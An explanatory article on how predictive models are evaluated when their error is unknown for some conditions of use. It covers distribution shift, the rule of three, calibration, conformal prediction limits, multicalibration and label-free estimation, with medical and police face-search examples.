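# How predictive models are evaluated when their error is not known for every condition of use

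## What does it mean for a model's error to be unknown?

A predictive model uses known facts about a case to guess one that is not yet known. Hospitals use such models to estimate a patient's risk of dying, banks to judge whether a borrower will repay, and weather services to forecast rain. Before relying on a model, people usually test it on cases whose true answers (the outcomes, or labels) they already have, and measure how often or how badly it goes wrong. Then they use it on other cases, in other places and later years, where nobody has measured its error.

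Statisticians, doctors, forecasters and engineers have had to decide what they may claim about a model when they don't know its error for every condition of use. General-purpose AI systems raise the same problem on a larger scale, because very many people use a single system for purposes that no test set covers.

### Error and error rate

The error of one prediction is the difference between what the model predicts and what happens, and the evaluator has to choose how to score it. For a yes-or-no answer, the simplest rule scores a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0. For a temperature forecast, the score might be the number of degrees by which the forecast missed, or the square of that number. The choice of rule can change which forecaster scores better. Suppose one forecaster misses by 1 degree every day, while another is exact on nine days out of ten and misses by 5 degrees on the tenth.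 The second forecaster has a smaller average miss (0.5 against 1) but a larger average squared miss (2.5 against 1).

An error rate is the average of these scores over a population of cases. In symbols:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $X$ its inputs, $Y$ the outcome and $\ell$ the scoring rule, or loss function. $P$ is the population, meaning which cases occur and how often. $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average over that population, so it is undefined without a $P$. Testers almost never have the whole population, so they average over a sample instead. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calls this sample average the empirical risk. It approximates the error rate for the population the sample came from.

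In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. Its error rate was 30% in West Virginia and 39% in Maryland. Both figures are correct, and the model's overall error rate is undefined until someone specifies which people are included and in what proportions.

### What an average hides

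A context is a condition under which people use a model, such as a hospital, a region, a year or a kind of task. Take a program that recognises spoken commands. Indoors, where 95% of its use happens, it gets 2% of commands wrong. In the street, with the other 5% of use, it gets 40% wrong. The average error weights each context by its share of use:

$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.019 + 0.020 = 0.039$$

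The 3.9% average does not match the error in either place, and slightly more than half of all the mistakes happen in the street. If the program becomes popular with cyclists and street use grows to half of the total, the average becomes $0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.21$, or 21%, even though the error in each place has not changed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this pattern as sub-population shift, in which the groups stay the same and only their shares change. To calculate the 21% in advance, a developer would need to have recorded the error in each place, not just the average.

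The average error rate of British police face searches also combines very different rates for different groups. Officers submit a photograph of an unknown person, and software compares it with custody photographs and returns those whose similarity score exceeds a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of that software which included searches for people who were not in the database, so any candidate returned was false. At a threshold of 0.8, the software returned a false candidate in 2.7% of these searches. The rate was 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rate for Black subjects was itself an average of 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

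The laboratory also recalculated the results for different mixes of people. At a looser threshold of 0.7, the chance that a search returned a false candidate was 0.34 with equal numbers from each ethnic group and sex. Weighting the searches by the census of England and Wales lowered it to 0.15, and weighting them by arrest numbers lowered it to 0.13. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that police forces run about 25,000 searches a month, that officers check every match by eye, and that the department has bought a replacement algorithm. The police inspectorate's report, HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, has since found those safeguards inconsistent.

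### Few cases and varying contexts

A measured error rate is uncertain partly because it comes from a limited number of cases. If testers draw $n$ independent cases from a population in which the model fails with probability $p$, their measured rate will typically miss $p$ by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, the standard error. For a true rate of 2%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points with 100 cases and 0.14 points with 10,000. Testers can make it as small as they need by drawing more cases from the same population.

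Variation between contexts does not shrink with more data from the same context. Ten thousand commands spoken indoors, or even a million, would measure the 2% error rate there very precisely but would not reveal the 40% error rate in the street. In the face-search test, the figure of 9.9% for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 points, which photographs of more Black women would reduce but photographs of more White men would not.

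*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) discusses a model that estimates the risk of dying in hospital from COVID-19. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Over all groups together, observed deaths were 0.65 times the number predicted. The 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the ratio in the next group of patients, ran from 0.23 to 1.89. In a new hospital, the model might predict more than four times as many deaths as occur, or barely half as many. The paper calls a single test in one place and period "only a snapshot". Adding patients to the same 24 groups would make the estimate of each group's ratio more precise, but the groups would still differ.

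A test in which nothing goes wrong needs separate treatment, because the standard-error formula then returns zero, as if the testers had proved the model perfect. Suppose each of $n$ independent trials fails with probability $p$. The chance of no failures at all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a spotless record would still turn up 5% of the time:

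$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -2.996$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a certain complication can rule out, at this level of confidence, a risk much above 1 in 100, but not a risk of 1 in 200.

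The $n$ in the rule must count only cases from the population in question. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups defined by age or sex. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a given side effect, the upper bound on its rate is 0.1%. If only 150 of those patients were over eighty, the bound for people over eighty is 2%.

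The bound also depends on the trials being independent. At the strictest threshold in the face-search test, 0.9, the software returned no false candidates in 3,914 searches, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.08%. But the photographs showed only 401 people, and software that mistakes one picture of a person for a stranger may well do the same with the next. A cautious analyst would therefore count people instead of photographs, which gives a bound of 3/401, or about 0.75%. Even that bound holds only for the conditions of the test. The laboratory searched a database of about 180,000 images, whereas the police search about 19 million, which gives the software far more faces to confuse.

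### Calibration

Many models output a probability instead of a yes or no, so people can also evaluate their calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% probability happen. A calibrated model can still be unhelpful. For example, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

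Calibration also depends on the population in which it is measured. Suppose a model gives every patient in two equally large hospitals a 10% risk, when the true risk is 5% in the first hospital and 15% in the second. The model is perfectly calibrated over both hospitals together, but it overestimates risk in the first and underestimates it in the second.

A model's predicted risks can become less accurate even while it still ranks patients by risk about as well as before. Van Calster and colleagues describe how this happened to EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of death after heart surgery, over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died, against an average prediction of 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, nearly three times the actual rate. Over the same period, the model's c-statistic,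 the chance that it gives a patient who dies a higher predicted risk than one who survives, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

### Distribution shift

EuroSCORE's later patients differed from its earlier ones. Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the cases on which people built or tested a model and those on which they use it. A population of cases has two parts, the mix of inputs and the relation between inputs and outcomes, and either can change:

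$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

Statisticians call a change in the inputs alone covariate shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a program that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons, where the correct labels are still "cat" and "dog". A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is called concept shift. The textbook's example is the American names for soft drinks, which vary by region, so a name that is right in one state can be wrong in another. Concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged, and then nobody can detect it without outcomes.

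Real shifts usually mix the two. Cai and colleagues, who mention a sepsis model that performed "substantially worse" in American hospitals than its vendor had claimed, devised a way to separate them. Write $P$ for West Virginia and $Q$ for Maryland, and let $r_P(x)$ and $r_Q(x)$ be the model's average error in each state among people with characteristics $x$. Let $S$ be a shared population, weighted towards the sorts of people common in both states. The rise in error then splits exactly:

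$$R_Q - R_P = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[r_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[r_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[r_Q - r_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]\big)$$

The first term is large if Maryland has more of the people whom the model already found hard in West Virginia, and giving those people more weight in training may help. The middle term is large if people of the same description have different chances of having a job in the two states, which calls for new outcomes from Maryland or more facts about each person. The last term captures the effect of people who are common in Maryland but rare or absent in West Virginia, and the remedy is to survey them. The split among the three terms depends somewhat on the choice of $S$, though Cai and colleagues found that varying it changed their qualitative conclusions little.

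They need the shared population because $r_P(x)$ is undefined for kinds of people who never occur in $P$. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) criticizes older theory for a related problem: it averages the change in the input-outcome relation over inputs that may never occur in one of the two populations. Data from that population do not determine the relation for such inputs, so the size of the change is undefined.

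### Why the error may be unknown

Sometimes the outcomes arrive late or never. A bank that grants a twenty-year mortgage may wait most of that time to learn whether its prediction was right. It never learns whether its predictions about the applicants it turned away were right, because they had no loan to repay.

In other cases testers have plenty of outcomes, but the people they come from don't represent those the model will be used on. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had blood from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used university students as the healthy comparison. A model could separate those two groups almost perfectly by age, hormones or diet, none of which distinguishes a sick older man from a healthy one.

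There can also be more contexts than anyone could test. A translation app that handles 100 languages covers 9,900 directions of translation. If it is used for twenty subjects, from cookery to contract law, there are 198,000 contexts. Bilingual readers would have to mark almost six million sentences to test thirty in each context, and even a perfect score on thirty sentences is consistent with a failure rate of about 10%. Statisticians have also proved that some limits of this kind would remain with any budget.

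Some models alter what they predict. Suppose a lender notices that applicants in leather shoes repay more often than applicants in trainers, and begins to lend accordingly. Applicants soon find out and buy leather shoes without becoming any better at repaying, so the error measured beforehand no longer applies. In a hospital, doctors warned that a patient is likely to die may treat the patient, who then survives. The prediction looks like a mistake, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment.

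People may disagree on what counts as an error. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which seven expert radiologists judged whether each of 100 chest X-rays showed pneumonia. All seven agreed on 52. They split four to three on 11, so if one radiologist changed their mind, a model's right answer could become a wrong one.

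## Why can error not be measured separately for every context?

Suppose an evaluator describes each use of a model by twenty yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the user is over sixty or whether the text is in English. These attributes define $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ contexts. By the rule of three, 300 cases without a failure give an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate in one context. Testing every context that thoroughly would take about 315 million cases with known outcomes, and each additional attribute would double that number.

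Even 315 million cases are enough only if the evaluator can choose them to fill every context equally. Cases collected from ordinary use include each context only as often as it occurs. If a context makes up one use in ten million, an evaluator should expect to collect 3 billion cases to find 300 from that context.

Assumptions can replace some of this data. If each attribute adds a fixed amount to the error rate regardless of the others, the evaluator has to estimate only 21 numbers (a starting rate and one adjustment per attribute) instead of a million. But attributes can interact. A speech program may handle a strong accent indoors and a familiar accent in the street but fail on a strong accent in the street, and only cases with that combination would reveal the failure. Much of the research on error by context is therefore about how little a statistician can assume and still guarantee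 something useful.

### The reference class problem

An evaluator who knows a model's error rates for many groups still has to decide which rate applies to a given case. Suppose a model misdiagnoses 4% of patients over eighty, 12% of patients with diabetes and 7% of patients at a certain rural hospital. An 82-year-old with diabetes arrives at that hospital. The patient belongs to all three groups, but none of these rates is the error rate for patients who belong to all three.

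Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn discussed it in 1866 and Hans Reichenbach in the twentieth century. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it arises in every main interpretation of probability, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) applies the point to medicine. A doctor who treats probabilities as degrees of belief still has to decide which facts about other patients should determine the belief about the current patient.

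Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, retell a standard example. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Ten of the crowd are Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid, and three are Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% judging by the crowd, 10% judging by the Scouts and 33% judging by the Canadians. (With these particular numbers there is a way out. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one payer must be both, and that can only be Alfred. If twenty people had paid, the counts would leave the question open.)

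Narrowing the class eventually leaves too little data, because a class of people who match Alfred in every respect contains only Alfred. Widening it adds data, but from people who resemble him less. The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed that a reference class should be homogeneous, meaning that no further division of it would change the rate. Checking this would require trying every possible division, and a finite sample has too few people to test them all.

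### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Statisticians can guarantee something without choosing a reference class, if they settle for an average over all cases. Conformal prediction is a way of turning any model's guesses into ranges that contain the outcome at a chosen rate. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. With invented numbers and a target of 80%, the common "split" version goes as follows:

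1. Fit the model on some patients, and hold back nine others whose outcomes are known.
2. Record how far the model misses for each of the nine. In order of size, the misses are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 12 mmHg.
3. Add one to the number of held-back patients and take 80% of the result, rounding up if necessary. Here that is $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, so the cut-off is the eighth smallest miss, 7 mmHg.
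4. For a new patient whose predicted fall is 12 mmHg, give the range $12 \pm 7$, or 5 to 19 mmHg.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the nine, the new miss is equally likely to have any rank among the ten misses. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case it is no larger than 7. This is true however good or bad the model is, although a poor model will have large misses and so produce wide ranges. The only requirement is exchangeability, which means that the new case and the held-back cases are equally likely to have come in any order.

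The method also needs at least 19 held-back cases to give a useful 95% range. With only 18, the width would be set by the 19th smallest miss, which does not exist, so the range has to be infinite. Running the method separately in each of the million contexts would therefore take at least 19 million cases, and with 19 cases per context, the width of each range would depend only on the largest miss in that context.

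If an outcome outside its range counts as an error, a 95% guarantee means an error rate of at most 5%, averaged over all patients. Barber and colleagues point out that a doctor's ranges could therefore be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. If under-25s make up 4% of patients and the ranges are right for 99% of everyone else, the overall rate is $0.96 \times 0.99$, or just over 95%.

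### No useful guarantee at every input

Patients would prefer ranges that are right 95% of the time for people exactly like them. Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the population. In Barber and colleagues' restatement, any method that achieves the guaranteed rate at almost every input, whatever the population, must give ranges of infinite expected length at almost every input that has no chance of recurring exactly.

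The idea of the proof is that a sample cannot rule out a surprise in a small enough spot. Take a patient with measurements $x$, precise enough that no other patient shares them. Now imagine a second population that matches the real one except among patients very close to $x$, whose outcome is always some number $y$, however absurd. If those patients are one in a million, a sample of 1,000 has at most a 0.1% chance of including any of them. The statistician will almost always have the same data in both populations, and so will give the same range at $x$. In the altered population that range must contain $y$ at least 95% of the time. In the real one it must therefore contain $y$ at least 94.9% of the time, and making the spot smaller brings the figure as close to 95% as one likes. Since $y$ could have been any number, the range $C(x)$ must contain every number with probability at least 0.95:

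$$\mathbb{E}[\text{length of } C(x)] = \int \mathbb{P}(y \in C(x))\, dy \;\ge\; \int 0.95\, dy = \infty$$

One method does meet the target, but it ignores the data. It gives a range that includes every number 95% of the time and an empty range the other 5%.

The theorem applies to inputs such as exact measurements, which do not recur, and a larger budget doesn't help with them. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, cite similar impossibility results for estimating the average outcome at an input, and an error rate at an input is one such average. The theorem doesn't apply to the million contexts made from yes-or-no attributes, because those recur and an evaluator with enough money could test each one.

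Statisticians can avoid the theorem's limitation by assuming that similar inputs have similar outcomes. Cases near $x$ then provide information about $x$, and some methods produce ranges that contain the outcome at a rate approaching the intended one at each input as the sample grows. This assumption is often reasonable for blood pressure. But the guarantees hold only in the limit of large samples, and someone has to judge how quickly outcomes can change from one input to the next.

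### Every group above a minimum size

Barber and colleagues also tried a weaker target, which requires 95% coverage (the share of outcomes that fall inside their ranges) in every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population, say 10%, but lets the ranges fail for rarer groups. A crude way to meet this target is to use 99.5% ranges for everyone, so that only 0.5% of all outcomes fall outside. Even if all of those misses fell in a single group with a tenth of the patients, the error rate in that group would be 5%.

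Their main theorem shows that essentially no method beats the crude one, because "every group" includes groups that nobody would think of defining. If no two patients have identical measurements, any set of patients can be defined by their measurements, so the patients with the most extreme outcomes count as a group. A method that must be right for 95% of any such group needs ranges wide enough to cover extreme outcomes, and it must use wide ranges for everyone because those patients cannot be identified in advance.

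How much wider the range must be depends on how common extreme misses are. If the model's misses follow a bell curve, a 99.5% range is 43% wider than a 95% range. If they follow a distribution with much heavier tails, Student's $t$ with two degrees of freedom, it is more than three times as wide. The minimum number of held-back cases also rises from 19 to 199, and protecting every group down to 1% of the population raises it to 1,999.

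### Groups named in advance

If evaluators list the groups they care about and those groups don't overlap, they can run conformal prediction separately in each one. The guarantee then holds for each group with no assumption beyond exchangeability, but every group needs enough held-back cases of its own.

Most people belong to several groups of interest at once, by age, sex and region for example. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handle overlapping groups by replacing the single cut-off with one that varies from person to person. They fit it by quantile regression, a technique that finds a boundary with a chosen share of the misses below it. Each group has its own adjustment, and a person's cut-off is the sum of the adjustments for the groups they belong to. The new case goes into the fit too, with a trial value in place of its unknown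 miss, which puts it on the same footing as the held-back cases. For a list of $|\mathcal{G}|$ groups, $n$ held-back cases and a target of $1-\alpha$, the coverage in each group $G$ then satisfies

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \text{coverage in } G \;\le\; 1-\alpha + \frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{(n+1)\,P(G)}$$

The lower limit holds for any sample size. The upper limit, which also requires the misses to vary continuously, shows how much wider than necessary the ranges might be. With 20 groups, the smallest making up 5% of the population, and 20,000 held-back cases, a 90% target gives between 90% and 92% coverage in the smallest group. With 2,000 cases, the upper limit is above 100%, so it is no help. Including the new case in the fit matters in practice, because in simulations ordinary quantile regression, which leaves it out, fell noticeably short of its target once there was one adjustment for every ten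 or twenty cases.

The list of groups can even be infinite if the groups are simple enough. Barber and colleagues measure simplicity by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points from which the groups on the list can pick out every subset. For all groups of patients within a certain distance of a given patient, with twenty measurements per patient, the dimension is only 21. When the dimension is small compared with $\delta n/(\log n)^2$, they can guarantee coverage for every group on the list above size $\delta$, with ranges close to the best of their kind. If the groups can pick out every subset of almost any $2n+2$ points, they can do no better than the crude method.

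Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a similar idea for models that output probabilities. In Roth and Tolbert's version, a model is multicalibrated if its average prediction is within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of the observed frequency in every group on a list. The groups can overlap, and they can depend on the predictions, as in "everyone to whom the model gives a 20% risk".

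A simple procedure achieves it by finding a group where the average prediction is off by more than $\epsilon$, shifting all the predictions in that group by the difference, and repeating. The earlier model gave every patient in two equally large hospitals a 10% risk, when the true risks were 5% and 15%. The procedure lowers all predictions in the first hospital by 5 points and raises all those in the second by 5. If a group makes up a share $\mu$ of the population and its predictions are off by $g$ on average, each correction lowers the model's mean squared error by $\mu g^2$. That error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must stop after at most about $1/(\epsilon^2\mu)$ rounds, where $\mu$ is now the share of the smallest group.

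The amount of data multicalibration needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, which doubles when a thousand groups become a million. But it also grows with $1/\mu$, which is a million if a million contexts are equally common. The counting argument therefore still applies to small groups, which need a lot of data, even though multicalibration can cover a great many large, overlapping groups with relatively little.

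### Shifts and neighbourhoods

Restricting a population to one group can be seen as an extreme change in the mix of cases, since it removes everyone else. Gibbs and colleagues use this idea to extend their guarantee to milder changes, such as a population in which older people are twice as common as before. The evaluator names a family of possible reweightings, and the ranges keep their coverage under all of them. The guarantee requires the relation between inputs and outcomes to stay the same, so it covers covariate shift but not concept shift.

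One experiment tested the method by predicting the rate of violent crime in American communities from their population, income, age structure and racial make-up. It used 650 communities to fit the model, 650 to set the ranges and 694 to test them. The ranges were meant to contain the true rate 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal prediction met this target on average, but missed it when the communities were reweighted by their share of Black, White, Hispanic or Asian residents. The new method met the target under all four reweightings.

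If the family has more adjustable parameters than there are held-back cases, the method returns an infinite range for everyone. For very rich families, Gibbs and colleagues therefore restrain the fit, which gives up exact coverage, and estimate how far coverage differs from the target under each reweighting. In the crime data, they estimated that the ranges would contain the true rate too rarely in communities with many older residents and more often than necessary in wealthy ones.

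*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) objects that people rarely know the right family of shifts, and that the stronger guarantee can produce ranges too wide to be useful. The objection is fair, since a guarantee over the wrong family doesn't protect against the shift that occurs. According to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), if the shift is arbitrary and unknown, the remaining option is an online method that guarantees coverage only on average over the stream of cases, so it could be wrong for a whole month and compensate with better coverage later.

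Lee and Ren avoid listing groups by asking for good coverage in most small neighbourhoods of inputs. The evaluator chooses how to draw neighbourhoods at random. Let $A$ be the error rate in a randomly drawn neighbourhood, so that $A$ itself varies. An ordinary conformal guarantee limits the mean of $A$. Lee and Ren limit the mean of a higher power:

$$\mathbb{E}[A^k] \le \alpha^k, \qquad\text{which implies}\qquad \mathbb{P}(A \ge t) \le (\alpha/t)^k$$

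With $\alpha = 10\%$, the ordinary guarantee ($k=1$) allows up to half of all neighbourhoods to have an error rate of 20% or more. This limit falls to a quarter with $k=2$ and an eighth with $k=3$.

To control the square of an error rate, Lee and Ren assign two held-back cases to each neighbourhood and measure how often the ranges miss both. If the error rate in a neighbourhood is $A$, the chance of missing two independent cases is $A^2$. In practice they weight cases by closeness instead of drawing a sharp boundary. Larger values of $k$ need far more data because they require estimating how often the ranges miss $k$ cases out of $k$. For $k=5$ and a 10% error rate, this happens once in 100,000 tries. Lee and Ren recommend $k=2$, and in their simulations they used 500 cases to fit the model and 2,000 to set the ranges. Their only assumption about the population is that all cases are independent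 draws from it. The guarantee doesn't identify the quarter of neighbourhoods where the error may be high, so a patient cannot tell whether their neighbourhood is one of these.

### Groups that nobody named

A list of groups can only include groups that someone has thought of and recorded. Medical imaging researchers use the term "hidden strata" for groups of patients that differ in ways the labels don't record. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. Many of the X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" in a hospital's archive therefore show patients with a drain already in place, and a model can score well by detecting the tube.

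Suppose 80% of the collapsed lungs in a test set are being treated with a chest drain, and the model finds 95% of those but only 60% of the rest. Overall it finds $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 88\%$. But it misses 40% of the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. If nobody recorded which images show a drain, the evaluator can calculate only the overall 88%.

To search for such groups, a radiologist can look through the model's mistakes for something they have in common. A programmer can train a second model to predict where the first will fail, or cluster the images by the first model's internal representations and compare error rates between clusters.

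Disagreement between two models can also reveal error. Roth and Tolbert consider two models that fit the data equally well on every listed group but often give the same person very different risks. The people on whom the models differ greatly form two groups, those given a much higher risk by the first model and those given a much higher risk by the second. In the larger group, the two average predictions are far apart, so at least one model must be wrong about the group's average, and outcomes from the group will show which. Correcting that model and repeating the comparison makes the two agree almost everywhere. Roth and Tolbert estimate, leaving out constant factors, that about 34,000 cases would bring two reasonably accurate models within 5 percentage points of each other for 95% of people. They don't claim to have solved the problem for a single individual. Models that agree can also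 both be wrong, since two models that rely on the chest drain will agree about the patients they both miss.

An evaluator who checks many groups will also find some that look bad only by chance. Suppose a model's true error rate is 5% everywhere, and an evaluator tests it on 400 cases described by twenty evenly split yes-or-no attributes. Pairs of attributes, such as "over sixty and at night", define 760 groups of about 100 cases each. Each group has a 2.8% chance of containing ten or more errors, so the evaluator should expect about twenty groups to show at least double the true error rate.

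The standard correction is to require stronger evidence from each group when many groups are tested. To keep the chance of any false alarm among the 760 groups below 5%, the evaluator would have to ignore any group with fewer than 16 errors in 100. A group whose true error rate is 10%, twice the average, would have 16 or more errors only 4% of the time, so the evaluator would nearly always miss it.

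It is usually better to look for suspicious groups in one set of cases and then test only the most suspicious one on new cases. With only one group to test, ten errors in 100 new cases are enough evidence, and a model with a true error rate of 10% in that group will make at least ten errors 55% of the time.

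## Can error be estimated before any outcomes are known?

A clinic uses a model that diagnoses flu in every patient with a fever. Last month it saw 1,000 patients, and laboratory tests showed that 100 of them had flu. Of those 100, 90 had a fever, and so did 90 of the other 900. The model missed 10 cases of flu and raised 90 false alarms, so its error rate was 10%. This month the clinic has again seen 1,000 patients, and 500 of them have a fever, but the laboratory is closed, so there are no test results to check the diagnoses against.

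Perhaps flu has spread. If patients with and without flu develop fevers as often as before, 500 of the 1,000 patients must have flu. The model then misses 50 of them and raises 50 false alarms, so its error rate is still 10%. Or perhaps a neighbouring clinic has started sending over its feverish patients, half of whom have flu, as was the case for feverish patients last month. The model then raises 250 false alarms and misses about 6 cases, so its error rate is 26%. The clinic's records are the same in both cases, so any method that calculates the error from them gives the same answer for both and is wrong for at least one.

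If a model has a 10% error rate on a set of new cases with yes-or-no outcomes, its error rate would be 90% if every outcome were reversed. The inputs are identical in both situations, so an estimator that doesn't use the outcomes must return the same number for both, and that number is off by at least 40 percentage points in one of them. The same argument applies to any model and any amount of data.

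*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that even someone who knows everything about the old cases and all the inputs of the new ones can determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new cases only if their assumptions leave a single possible relation between the new inputs and outcomes. Someone who knew that relation could also build the best possible model, so estimating error is in general as hard as finding the best predictor. Ben-David and colleagues (2010) had proved the related result that, without further assumptions, old cases with outcomes and new cases without them are not enough to learn a good model for the new population.

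### Reweighting old cases

If the clinic knows that only its mix of patients has changed (covariate shift), it can reuse last month's results. It weights each old case by how much more common such cases have become, which statisticians call importance weighting:

$$\hat R_Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the frequencies of input $x$ among the old and new cases. The number of feverish patients rose from 180 to 500, so each old case with a fever gets a weight of 2.78. The number without a fever fell from 820 to 500, so each of those old cases gets a weight of 0.61. The 90 false alarms become 250 and the 10 missed cases become 6, which gives the 26% above. Analysts can't count groups this way when each patient has dozens of measurements, so they usually train a second model to tell old cases from new ones and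 convert its odds into weights.

Reweighting can't estimate the error rate for a group that is missing from the old cases. Suppose 100 of this month's 1,000 patients are infants, and the clinic saw none last month. Then $p(x)$ is zero for infants, and there are no old cases to reweight. If the estimate for the other 900 patients is 26%, the error rate over all 1,000 could be anywhere from 23% to 33%. If a group was rare rather than missing, reweighting still gives an estimate, but a less certain one. If ten of 1,000 old cases come from a group that now makes up half of all cases, each of the ten has a weight of 50, and the estimate is about as uncertain as one from 40 unweighted cases.

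The method also gives a wrong answer when something other than the mix has changed. During a flu epidemic, the clinic would estimate 26% when the true figure was 10%. A thermometer that read a degree too high would also increase recorded fevers, and reweighting would treat those patients as truly feverish. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on such estimates has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where a change comes from. It considers data faults and population changes that happen together.

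### When the outcomes shift too

For the epidemic, the clinic needs a different assumption, called label shift. The share of patients with flu may change, but fever must be as common as before among patients with flu and among those without it. If 90% of patients with flu and 10% of the others have fevers, and 50% of all patients now have one, then the share with flu, $s$, satisfies $0.9s + 0.1(1-s) = 0.5$, so $s$ is 50%.

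Sparse joint shift, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou proposed in 2022, allows a few inputs to change along with the outcome. Write $x_I$ for those few inputs and $x_{\text{rest}}$ for the others. The assumption is that

$$Q(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_I, y) = P(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_I, y)$$

Suppose the clinic is also seeing more children. Last month, 95% of children with flu had a fever, and so did 25% of children without it. This month 60% of children have a fever, so half of all the children must have flu, because $0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. The model misdiagnoses 5% of the children with flu and 25% of the others, which is 15% of all the children. The clinic does the same calculation for adults, then averages the two error rates, weighted by this month's shares of children and adults. Usually nobody knows which inputs have changed, so an algorithm looks for a small set of changed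 inputs that lets the reweighted old cases match the new inputs.

A new strain of flu would violate the assumption. Say half of all patients have flu, but the new strain causes a fever in only half of them. Then 30% of patients have a fever, and the label-shift equation gives a flu share of 25% and an error rate of 10%, when the true error rate is 30%. The clinic can't detect the problem from temperature alone, but with more measurements it might notice that no mixture of last month's patients resembles this month's.

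### The model's own confidence

Many models attach a probability to each answer. If those probabilities are calibrated on the new cases, their average is the accuracy, so an average confidence of 92% implies an error rate of 8%. But nobody can check calibration on the new cases without outcomes, and modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. Engineers often correct this by temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. They choose the constant using old cases, so it may be wrong for the new ones.

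Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, adjust the calibration to the new mix of cases. Recall the model that gave every patient in two hospitals a 10% risk when the true risks were 5% and 15%. If three quarters of new patients come from the riskier hospital, a score of 10% ought to mean 12.5%. Their method, PAPE, works as follows:

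1. Train a model to tell old inputs from new ones, and use it to weight the old cases.
2. Fit a calibration curve to the weighted old cases. It converts each score into a probability $c$ that the outcome is positive.
3. Apply the curve to the new cases.
4. Average the score that each prediction $\hat y$ should expect under the chosen scoring rule $m$:

$$\hat m = \text{mean}\big[\,c\, m(\hat y, 1) + (1-c)\, m(\hat y, 0)\,\big]$$

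For accuracy, a positive prediction with $c = 0.8$ counts as 0.8 of a correct prediction. The estimate can be off by at most the curve's average calibration error. Białek and colleagues, three of whom work for the monitoring company NannyML, report that PAPE beat rival methods on more than 900 combinations of models and American census datasets. Their proof requires the relation between inputs and outcomes to stay the same, although they write that PAPE needs no assumptions about the nature of the shift. In the flu epidemic, PAPE would produce the same wrong estimate as reweighting.

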